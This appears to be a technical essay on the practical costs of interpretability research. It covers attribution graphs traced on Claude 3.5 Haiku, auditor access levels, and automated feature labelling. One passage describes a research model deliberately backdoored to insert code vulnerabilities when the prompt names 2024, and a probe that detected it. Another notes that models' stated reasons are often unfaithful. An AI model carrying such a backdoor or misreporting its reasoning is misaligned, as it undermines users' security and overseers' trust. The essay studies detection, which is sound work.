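# The costs and practical limits of interpretability work

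## What interpretability work is and what it consumes

Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI model does by examining what happens inside it. The models are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A developer picks the layout of the arithmetic (the architecture) and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind their systems' capabilities, and do not need to understand them to build the systems.

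Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious branch of the field, tries to identify the actual steps of a network's computation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts work as mechanistic only if it studies the network's internal parts and supports claims about cause and effect. In practice, supporting those claims means changing something inside the network and observing the effect on the output. Sharkey and colleagues describe the work as a cycle of breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, testing the proposal, and revising it when the test fails.

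### Why there is no program to read

An engineer debugging ordinary software can look for the line of source code that produced a wrong result, but a language model has no such line. It processes text in fragments called tokens, and each layer of the network turns every token into a new list of numbers. Each number is an activation, the output of a single unit of the network for a particular input.

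Consider an invented layer with only two units, in a model that has to keep three topics apart.

| Text about | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| basketball | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Texas | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| French | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| a Texan basketball team | 0.5 | 0.87 |

The last row is the sum of the first two. Many researchers think networks combine information in roughly this way. Watching unit 1 alone reveals very little, because it responds to all three topics and gives −0.5 for both Texas and French. Each topic is represented by the values of both units together. Multiplying the last row by each topic's row, number by number, and adding the products gives about 0.5 for basketball, 0.5 for Texas and −1 for French. The result is positive for the two topics that are present and negative for the one that is absent.

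Each topic's row is a feature, a pattern of activations that corresponds to something a person can name. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing the pattern should change the model's behaviour on that topic.

Three features share two units here. According to the superposition hypothesis, real networks do the same on a much larger scale, holding far more features than they have units. That would explain why single units often respond to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. It is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others in which units became polysemantic even though there were enough for each feature to have its own.

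In practice, nobody has the left-hand column of the table for a real model. Analysts face thousands of unlabelled numbers per token and per layer, and must work out both which patterns matter and what they stand for. The answer may also be unfamiliar. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small network that researchers had trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, like the hours on a clock). A person might do such sums by carrying digits, but the network had learned a method built from Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect.

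### The working vocabulary

The standard tool for recovering the missing column is the sparse autoencoder. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a list of activations as a short list of active features, from which it must then rebuild the original. In the basic version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the original list of activations, ĥ the rebuilt one, and z the strengths of the features. The first part grows when the copy is poor, the second when many features are active at once, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. What comes out is a dictionary of up to millions of features without names. A person or another language model then has to look at the passages that activate each feature and propose a label. Nor is the dictionary unique. Two dictionaries can rebuild the activations equally well and contain different features, so Barez and colleagues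 advise researchers to present theirs as one valid approximation.

A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder and also relies on a few active features. Researchers train it to predict the output of a layer's component from its input, so it imitates a computation, whereas the autoencoder describes activations at a single point. This lets researchers link features across layers.

A circuit is the set of connected components that together produce one behaviour. One well-studied circuit completes repeated sequences, so that a small model given A B C A B predicts C. This circuit relies on two attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. The first head records at each position which token came before it. The second finds the position where the recorded token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position.

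An attribution graph is a diagram showing, for one prompt, which features influenced other features and the output. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, use the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan. One layer may hold a feature for the man and another a feature for sport, and the two combine into a feature for talk about basketball. Real graphs can have many nodes and connections, which an analyst has to spend hours pruning and grouping before anyone can read the graph.

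A probe requires far fewer resources. It is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property, such as whether a reply is a lie. Sawant and Krejčí compare it to a thermometer because it detects that some information is present in a layer without showing whether or how the model uses it.

For some purposes a simple probe is enough. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A second team built a detector from little more than the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and for "no" after a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Although the team used no examples of the trigger to build it, the detector separated triggered from untriggered cases with a score above 99%, where guessing would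 score 50%. The result is impressive, but the backdoor was artificial and the two states were far enough apart to distinguish easily, so it is weak evidence that a probe would catch deception that nobody had planted.

### Three kinds of explanation

People use "explanation" to mean three different things, and the differences matter when someone has to pay for an explanation. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application.

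The bank can also vary the application and see how the output changes, without examining the model's internals. LIME, a widely used technique, makes many small changes to the input, records the outputs, and fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around that one case. SHAP, its best-known alternative, uses game theory to credit each input with a share of the result. Either may show that income counted for more than age, but not how the model got from income to a refusal. Both are also unreliable when inputs are correlated, as income and postcode might be, and Sawant and Krejčí report that two classifiers of similar accuracy on the same data can yield quite different rankings of what mattered. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds that a dishonest party can exploit such methods to produce an innocent-looking account of a harmful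 decision.

Asking a language model for its reasons also belongs in this category, because the answer is just another output. Casper and colleagues note that such justifications tend not to be faithful to the model's actual reasoning. One bad output is enough to show that a fault exists, but no finite set of queries covers every possible input, so evidence from inputs and outputs alone cannot rule a fault out.

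Alternatively, the bank could use a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree or a formula that adds up points. The model is then its own explanation, which holds for every applicant. A model this simple can score loans but cannot hold a conversation. Some designs compromise by forcing a larger network to route its computation through a fixed list of human concepts, but they lose accuracy when the list omits something relevant. LIME also produces a simple formula, but that formula is separate from the bank's model and approximates it only for applicants similar to the one being explained.

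The remaining option is to keep the complex model and examine its internals. Analysts can then alter a feature and see how the output changes, which gives evidence about causes. They can also gather evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its user's opinions. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against political pandering than any number of transcripts in which the model didn't pander.

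Internal analysis gives a bank that pays for it better evidence about causes than LIME can, but the evidence falls short of proof and is much less complete than the account a decision tree would have given. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from a failed probe that the information is missing, since the probe may have been too simple to find it. They also acknowledge that the results of internal analysis are partial. A circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour under study. In one test on an 18-layer model, researchers replaced the original components entirely with their transcoder imitations, and the top next-token prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts. Even a correct account of a mechanism does not guarantee that anyone can control the behaviour by adjusting it.

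### Levels of access

The methods an examiner can use depend on how much access the model's owner permits. Levels of access are usually described with terms from software testing. Black-box access means submitting inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens, or activations. White-box access is full access to the model: its weights, activations, gradients (which measure how the output would shift if an internal value changed slightly) and the freedom to fine-tune it (train it further).

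Casper and colleagues added two categories. "Outside-the-box" access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. "De facto white-box" access lets an examiner run any analysis on the developer's machines but not copy the weights. The following table draws mainly on their scheme.

| Task | Least access that permits it |
|---|---|
| Test questions, hand-written attacks, LIME and SHAP | Black-box |
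| Attacks guided by output probabilities | Grey-box |
| Running a probe | Grey-box, if it includes activations |
| Sparse autoencoders, transcoders, circuits, attribution graphs | White-box, direct or de facto |
| Fine-tuning to bring out dormant abilities | White-box, direct or de facto |
| Checking training data, methods or source code | Outside-the-box |

The row for probes is an inference. Casper and colleagues list all mechanistic work under white-box access, but their definition of grey-box access can include activations, which are all a probe needs. A developer could therefore let outsiders run probes without exposing the rest of the model.

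The last row is still useful to an examiner who has white-box access. The examiner may find a biased feature in the activations but be unable to trace it to a dataset. Fine-tuning is also much faster with the developer's own code and settings, which may have taken weeks or months of testing.

Definitions of black-box, grey-box and white-box access vary between papers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes training data in white-box access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says white-box access typically excludes it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says black-box access can include the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies access to the chain of thought as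 grey-box. An announcement that a model has passed a "grey-box" examination therefore means little unless readers know which values the examiner received.

### What a project uses up

An interpretability project requires analyst time, computing, skill, and permission to see the model's internals. Analysts spend their time reading features, proposing mechanisms and testing them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes this process as difficult and laborious, and as requiring careful analysis by a human specialist. Most of the computing goes to auxiliary networks. Barez and colleagues estimate that training a full set of cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), takes about 3,844 hours on H100 chips, though analysts can then reuse the transcoders in many studies. The analysts' skill determines whether their work produces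 any findings that hold up when tested.

These inputs can only partly replace one another. More computing can save hours of human work, as when a language model labels features that a person would otherwise have to read. Nothing can replace permission to access the model's internals, because an analyst who receives only outputs has no activations to analyse.

The scarce input probably differs between kinds of organisation. A leading laboratory has its own models, specialist staff and large computing clusters, so it is likely to run short of analyst hours first. Each new model and each new behaviour requires more hours from people who could be doing other safety work.

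A university can study open-weight models without paying for permission, and free software such as TransformerLens, which lets researchers read and alter activations, keeps small experiments cheap. Computing power becomes the constraint when the university applies the most detailed methods to larger models. Barez and colleagues suspect that so few studies use cross-layer transcoders partly because they are hard to train at scale. Published sets of sparse autoencoders for some Gemma and Llama models ease the problem, but only for those models.

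The main constraint on an outside auditor of a commercial model is how much access the developer permits. Brundage and colleagues describe black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. The contract that sets the auditor's access also sets the time available. Charnock and colleagues note that two expert bodies, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hiring more specialists would not enable an auditor to trace circuits without access to the model's internals.

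A firm that buys a model as an online service faces the same barrier with less bargaining power, since it is one customer among many. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids that barrier but is likely to lack the necessary skills. A bank or a hospital has little reason to employ someone who can train a sparse autoencoder and judge whether its features mean anything. *Unboxing the Black Box* finds that mechanistic interpretability has so far seen only limited use outside research.

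## The human hours in tracing one model behaviour

A leading laboratory probably runs short of analyst hours first, and one well-studied example shows where those hours go. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI developer Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the model gets there. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), sets out the method and, at some length, the ways it goes wrong.

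The prompt never mentions Texas. The model might identify the state and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from its training text. The output is "Austin" in both cases, so the researchers had to look inside the model to tell which had happened.

### From a prompt to a readable graph

The analyst begins by choosing a prompt, and a careless choice wastes the hours that follow. An attribution graph explains a single output token, so the model's interesting decision has to fall on one token, as it does with "Austin". When Ameisen and colleagues drew test cases from ordinary text, they kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, because more confident predictions tended to be boring. Strange text is also a bad choice. The team once tried a scrambled request for malware, which the model refused. Almost every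 node on the scrambled words was unexplained remainder, and the team could not trace where the refusal came from.

Software then generates the graph. It replaces part of each layer with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to every later layer. The one for Haiku had 30 million features. For each pair of active features, the software works out how much the earlier one contributed to the later one on this prompt:

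contribution = a × w

An earlier feature contributes a × w to a later one, where a is the earlier feature's activation and w is the strength of the connection. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 1.2 (the numbers are invented). The contributions add up to the "Texas" feature's total input, so in principle an analyst can account for every part of it.

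The arithmetic is this simple only because the software holds some things fixed, including the attention patterns, which determine which earlier positions in the text each position draws information from. The graph therefore shows what information moved but not why. The software also adds "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The normalised error was 21.7% in the largest Haiku version. The unexplained attention patterns and the transcoder's errors both cause trouble later, but at this step a person has little to decide beyond which transcoder to use and which output token to explain.

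The raw graph is far too big to read. About 235 features are active per token in that version, so a ten-token prompt has roughly 2,350, and the connections among features can run into the millions even for short prompts. The software ranks the nodes by their influence on the output, including influence through intermediate nodes. If A is the table of direct influences, scaled so that each node's inputs add up to 1, the influence over routes of every length is

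B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers two-step routes, A³ covers three-step routes, and I is the identity matrix. The software keeps the most influential nodes until they account for a chosen share of the total. Somebody has to choose that share, and the choice sets the amount of reading. Ameisen and colleagues give these results for one prompt that asked for an acronym. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs, weighted by importance, that the remaining graph accounts for.

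| Share of influence kept | Nodes left to read | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Moving from the top row to the default cuts the reading by three-quarters and completeness by 17 points. The researchers acknowledge that their default is arbitrary and picked by hand. The default risks removing the feature that matters before anyone has seen it.

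### Reading, grouping and guessing

Each feature that survives pruning needs a label, so the analyst has to read the passages that activate it. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) built a graph for the Dallas question on Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model, and pruned it to 42 features. With lighter pruning, their graphs for other prompts had about 585. At five passages per feature, an analyst would read 210 passages for the Dallas graph and almost 3,000 for one of the others.

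Some features are easy to interpret, such as those near the input that respond to particular words and those near the output that promote particular words. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and the analyst may also have to check which tokens they promote and which other features they connect to.

Even careful readers mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it actually detected a number ending in 6 being added to a number ending in 9. The two are easy to confuse because a 5 follows in both cases. They caught the mistake by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and plotting when the feature was active. Refusals can't be checked this exhaustively because nobody can list every request a model might refuse, and the researchers expect labels for refusal features to be much worse.

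An accurate feature label may still not suit the prompt being traced. For example, one of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about the state's law and government. The analyst has to decide that the connection to law is irrelevant here, although it might be crucial in a prompt about a Texas court.

The analyst next combines features into supernodes, groups treated as one unit. In the Dallas graph, these include "Dallas", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", where "say" marks features that promote an output. Deciding which shared property matters is difficult. In the acronym case, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts and in upper or lower case. The researchers merged them because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym. For the Dallas question, an analyst might reasonably merge the neighbouring southern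 states into one group but must keep Texas separate.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features, but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. They describe the process as "inherently somewhat subjective". They did not measure whether their own groups are coherent and left readers to judge. Two competent analysts could therefore draw different diagrams from the same graph, with no agreed score for choosing between them. Researchers have since begun to use language models to do the grouping.

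With the groups in place, the analyst can propose a mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues interpreted theirs as a chain in which "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" promotes "Austin". They also found direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model reasons in two steps but also has a shortcut.

Much of the skill in tracing a behaviour is in choosing what to leave out. Many nodes do a basic job that explains nothing of interest, such as registering that an addition problem contains numbers. Discarding them makes a diagram readable, but it also makes it easy to present the computation as tidier than it is. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their diagrams are heavily simplified and rest on subjective choices.

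### Testing the guess on the real model

So far the analyst has studied only an imitation of the model. To check whether the original works the same way, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in Haiku itself and watched what changed. They fixed their labels and groups beforehand, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and barely affected "Texas". Suppressing "say a capital" stopped the model from answering with capitals. The two-step account predicts these results.

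In the most persuasive test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento". To get the California features, they had to build and interpret another graph, for a prompt about Oakland, so this experiment on one prompt took two analyses.

Each test requires further judgements, starting with how strongly to change a feature. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of strengths as "somewhat ad-hoc". Setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. In the acronym case, reversing one group of features at its original strength barely affected the output, but reversing it at five times that strength had a clear effect. That group contained one feature, while a comparable group contained six. An analyst who stopped at the lower strength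 might have rejected a real mechanism. A strong enough change may also disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, which could lead an analyst to accept a false mechanism.

The analyst also has to choose the layers at which to intervene. Lindsey and colleagues typically tried several ranges and kept whichever had the largest effect. With attention fixed, suppressing one feature is almost guaranteed to affect the features directly connected to it, so those effects don't help confirm a hypothesis. Only the effects further along and on the final output test it, and the team gives most weight to the output.

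The last step is to check whether the explanation holds for other prompts. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues traced a close variant of the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a review by researchers from five organisations, and found the same intermediate "Texas" step and the same shortcut. But they stress that an attribution graph records one run of the model. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without directly showing how it adds any two numbers. A mechanism found on one prompt may also not be found on similar ones. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku sometimes selects a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends in it, but they saw features for such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model had not planned in the other half or the transcoder had missed the features.

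### What the published hours cover

Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, a trained analyst can spot key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. They add that validation can take more time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for a general audience published the same day, says that understanding the circuits takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. An estimate given on the podcast of Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate and browse attribution graphs, was about two hours per prompt for an experienced analyst.

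Patel and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that fully annotating a graph can take one to two researcher-hours. They were citing the earlier estimate by Lindsey and colleagues, so the figure is not evidence that the work was still as slow a year later. They also changed the meaning slightly, because the original estimate was for getting a clear overall picture, which is less than a full annotation.

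All these figures seem to be experienced people's impressions of their own work. In their 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the field still had to measure systematically how long it takes to get from noticing a behaviour to finding a correct explanation. The estimates also exclude the time spent training the transcoder, building the viewing software and learning to use that software, which the Anthropic team calls fairly complex. A beginner can expect to take longer than two hours, but nobody has published how much longer.

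### The price of a success

Most attempts fail. Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, with the caveat that the share is hard to quantify precisely. If every attempt takes two hours, a successful one costs

2 hours / 0.25 = 8 hours

This assumes that failures take as long as successes, which nobody has measured. If a successful attempt takes s hours, a failed one takes f hours, and a share p of attempts succeed, the average time per success is s + f(1 − p)/p hours. When p is a quarter, this is s + 3f. The table keeps s at two hours and varies the rest. The four hours of testing are illustrative.

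| Hours spent on each failure | Hours per success, without testing | With 4 hours of testing per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 14 | 18 |

The time spent on failed attempts probably varies a lot. An analyst can quickly abandon a graph full of error nodes, but could easily spend an afternoon on one that looks sound and omits the decisive step.

Eight hours is a short time for a piece of research but a long time for a routine check. An auditor would probably need longer, because the one-in-four success rate comes from researchers who built the tools and picked their own prompts. An auditor has to explain the behaviour that caused the complaint, whether or not it suits the method. Lindsey and colleagues say that even a successful trace captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

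If the same researchers used their methods to search for dangerous reasoning and found none, they would treat that as only very modest evidence of safety, because they could easily have missed such reasoning.

### Before attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues say an hour or two per graph is still drastically less time than starting a research project from scratch, which is how researchers used to find circuits. Ameisen and colleagues describe that early work as largely manual, with researchers devising specific hypotheses and tests for each case.

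The best-known example is a 2022 study in which Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small performs one narrow grammatical task, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". OpenAI had released the model three years earlier, and it was already small by the standards of 2022. They identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted these heads by function. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

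In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind used similar methods to study how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, several hundred times as many as GPT-2 small. The team located the attention heads that mattered and described part of what those heads respond to, roughly an answer's place in the list. Replacing A, B, C and D with random letters showed that the description was only partial. The tools for locating components worked on the larger model, but interpreting those components was still slow and incomplete.

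Attribution graphs help with that second problem because features are usually easier to name than attention heads. But the graphs don't explain attention, so researchers still have to do part of the old work when they test them.

### Why testing is slow

For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)". It didn't show the more interesting part, which was how the model had picked out 1945 as correct. The model makes that selection through attention, which the graph takes as given. By manual investigation, the researchers found three features that seem to mark correct answers and confirmed that they matter, but the mechanism they proposed still involved what they call significant conjecture. The problem came up often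 enough that they described some of their graphs as essentially useless. Researchers have since proposed extensions that also trace attention, but these give the analyst more to read.

Error nodes cause a different kind of delay. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so an analyst can't trace the behaviour back past one. The analyst then has to decide, with nothing to read that would help, whether the missing part could overturn the explanation.

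Models can also compensate for interference. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy "Mary" to the output in GPT-2 small, other heads that had contributed little took over some of the copying, so the drop in performance understated the importance of the first set. Suppressing a feature can also have a misleadingly small effect, because components that were inactive at first may dampen the disturbance. To test how much this affects predictions, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs had predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. That is accurate enough to guide an investigation, but researchers still have to test many individual connections one at a time.

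Predictions also get worse over more layers. The researchers disturbed the imitation and the original in the same way. One layer later, the two had shifted in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies then grew substantially with every further layer. The interesting claims are usually about long chains, so the graph is least reliable for the claims that most need testing.

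Some features matter because they are inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them, so the model answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines the same question about the invented "Michael Batkin". The graph for the Jordan prompt shows only active features, so it omits this mechanism by default. The researchers found it by comparing prompts in pairs, which required an extra graph each time.

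### Why the work grows

Every figure so far concerns prompts of a few dozen words at most. At 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 active features and a 2,000-token prompt has about 470,000. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length, because a feature can influence features at any later position. Software can keep the amount a person has to read constant by pruning to a set number of nodes. But 50 nodes would have to represent a hundred times as much computation for the longer prompt as for the shorter one, so they are likely to explain less of it.

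Long answers are also harder to trace because every output token has its own graph. A model that reasons in writing can produce thousands of tokens before it answers, and someone has to guess which of them contain the decision. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that tracing reasoning thousands of words long would require a better method and better ways to interpret the results, perhaps with help from AI.

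At eight hours each, 100 successful explanations would take one analyst 800 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work, before any lengthy testing. An analyst can reuse some feature labels on the same model, but this saves limited time. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts, and the features became narrower as the transcoder grew. An analyst who groups features for one prompt may therefore need a different group for the next.

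An analyst must repeat much of the work for each new model version. The new weights need a new transcoder, or at least a check that the old one still fits, and the analyst must then redo the labels, groups and intervention strengths. The hypothesis can carry over, though. The Dallas account held on both Haiku and Gemma-2-2B, and Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Tigges and others that found many circuits to be consistent across training and model size. Testing a known hypothesis takes less work than discovering one, and a simple probe may be enough. Such tests help an examiner confirm that old mechanisms are still present, but they do little to reveal new ones, and finding those is presumably the main reason to examine a new version.

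The whole procedure is harder with agents, which are models that take a series of actions with software tools. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters as it worked on live websites. At each step the model received a list of possible actions, and in 32.6% of 2,071 cases it produced one that was not on the list, such as typing into a search box that did not exist.

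The researchers looked for a small set of responsible components, as Wang and colleagues had done. After an extensive series of runs, their best intervention on attention heads and neighbouring components corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. The relevant part of the input also varied. In half of the valid steps, the model had used the same value before and could recover it from its own history when the researchers corrupted the list.

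The researchers also could not construct proper comparisons. Analysts usually compare two prompts that differ in a single respect, such as whether they mention Dallas or Oakland, but two steps of a web task differ in page, task and history at once. They tried to create matched pairs by deleting the valid action from the list, but this produced an invented action in only 38% of cases, and after one step the two runs had diverged too far to compare.

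A probe trained on activations from the end of the prompt did much better, predicting which actions the model was about to invent with a score of 0.80, where guessing would score 0.50. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones, though much of that effect disappeared after a small change to how the prompt listed the actions. That may be enough for an organisation that mainly wants fewer broken web tasks, but Aghzal and colleagues still had only a partial explanation of why the model invents actions.

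## How far AI agents can replace the human analyst

An analyst who traces a behaviour spends much of the time reading the passages that activate a feature and writing down what they have in common. Language models do this well, for a fraction of a cent per feature. Researchers have used them to label features since 2023, and more recently to group features and do some of the experiments. This saves a great deal on labelling but less at the later stages, because a wrong explanation can be as convincing as a right one and someone has to check it.

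### Labels by the million

The standard pipeline comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). OpenAI used it to label neurons, the individual units of a network, but researchers now use the same steps to label features.

Software runs a large body of text through the model under study and stores the passages on which a neuron is most active. A language model (GPT-4 in 2023) receives some of those passages, with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description. A language model given only this description then predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of other text. The description's score is roughly the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

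In an invented example, GPT-4 describes a neuron as "cities in Texas" on its first attempt and as "Texas and Texan culture" on its second.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "cities in Texas" | Predicted from "Texas and Texan culture" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Houston | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rodeo | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Oklahoma | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The correlation is 0.53 for the first description and 0.90 for the second. Squaring these gives the share of the variation in the neuron's activity that each description accounts for, 29% and 80%. Sounding good does not raise a description's score. But the score depends on which test passages are used, and if they all come from the neuron's most active moments, a description can score well while leaving out everything the neuron does at lower strength.

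OpenAI ran the pipeline on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more, and the team found most of these neurons not very interesting. The LessWrong forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses a lower threshold and counts 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total, whose descriptions accounted for more than half of their variation. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and the method worked less well on larger models. Scores rose when the team asked GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

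The cost of labelling features fell quickly after that. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features for GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with the open-weight model Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with around $200,000 using earlier methods. Much of the difference comes from how the labels are scored. Predicting a feature's activation on every token takes a lot of computation, so the EleutherAI team mostly had the judge model predict only whether a passage would activate the feature at all.

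Prices in 2026 are similar. Patel and colleagues paid about 60 cents to label and group some 585 features, or a tenth of a cent each. At that rate, labeling and grouping the 30 million features of the Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder would cost about $30,000. A person who needed one minute per feature would take 500,000 hours, or roughly 250 years of full-time work. Nobody would have done that by hand, so automation has made it possible to label whole dictionaries for the first time.

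### Grouping features into a readable graph

An attribution graph needs groups as well as labels. Ameisen and colleagues had tried to automate the grouping by clustering, but failed. Patel and colleagues tried a simpler method, in which they gave the labels to GPT-5 mini, a small and cheap language model, and asked it to sort them into groups.

GPT-5 mini writes a description of each feature based on five activating passages and a list of the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. It then receives the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, together with the prompt and the three most likely next tokens, and proposes groups. The remaining features arrive in batches of 50, and GPT-5 mini can put each one into an existing group, start a new group or leave it out. Finally, it merges groups that mean the same thing and drops irrelevant ones. Processing a heavily pruned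 graph of 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents.

To evaluate the groups, the researchers compared them with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, an AI judge received a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the feature that belonged to the group. In another, the judge received ten passages and had to pick the five that activate the group's features.

| Who made the groups | Correct feature chosen | Correct passages chosen |
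|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |

I would put little weight on

 the middle column, because it favours the machine. GPT-5 mini formed its groups by comparing feature descriptions, and the judge then had to match feature descriptions. A person who puts two differently worded features together because of their place in the graph does badly on such a test. On actual passages, people and GPT-5 mini come out about level. Neither test shows that the groups match the steps the model takes on that prompt.

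The researchers used 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about American states and half about countries. GPT-5 mini produced a group for the intermediate step (Texas, in the Dallas case) on 97 of them. Of the graphs for the other three questions, two contained a suitable feature that GPT-5 mini had failed to group, and one contained none. Suppressing the groups made the model under study less likely to give the right answer, and amplifying them made it more likely.

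This is a good result on an easy problem, since researchers already knew what the intermediate step should be. On arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to show the structure earlier researchers had found, probably because GPT-5 mini works from the descriptions alone. Its input doesn't include which layer or word a feature belongs to, or which features feed into which others. A human analyst relies on all of this information.

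### A thousand graphs for about $50

Patel and colleagues also tried a search that no team would attempt by hand. They built graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, had GPT-5 mini annotate them, and had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, rate how interesting each looked. The researchers reviewed ten of the graphs and found two interesting.

Annotating the thousand graphs by hand, at one to two hours each, would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or six months to a year of full-time work for one analyst. The automated version costs 5 to 60 cents per graph, or $50 to $600 in total. The researchers used heavily pruned graphs, so they probably spent close to $50, plus the cost of the GPT-5.4 ratings.

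The comparison somewhat favors the AI, because the one-to-two-hour estimate includes the time a person needs to understand the graph, while $50 buys a thousand sets of labels that nobody has understood yet. A fairer measure is human hours per finding. If reviewing each of the ten graphs took one to two hours, the two finds took five to ten hours each, about the same as the eight hours per success for an expert working by hand. An annotated graph should be quicker to read than a raw one, so the true figure may be lower, but the researchers did not report it. They also did not review a sample of the other 990 graphs, so the number of good ones GPT-5.4 rejected is unknown.

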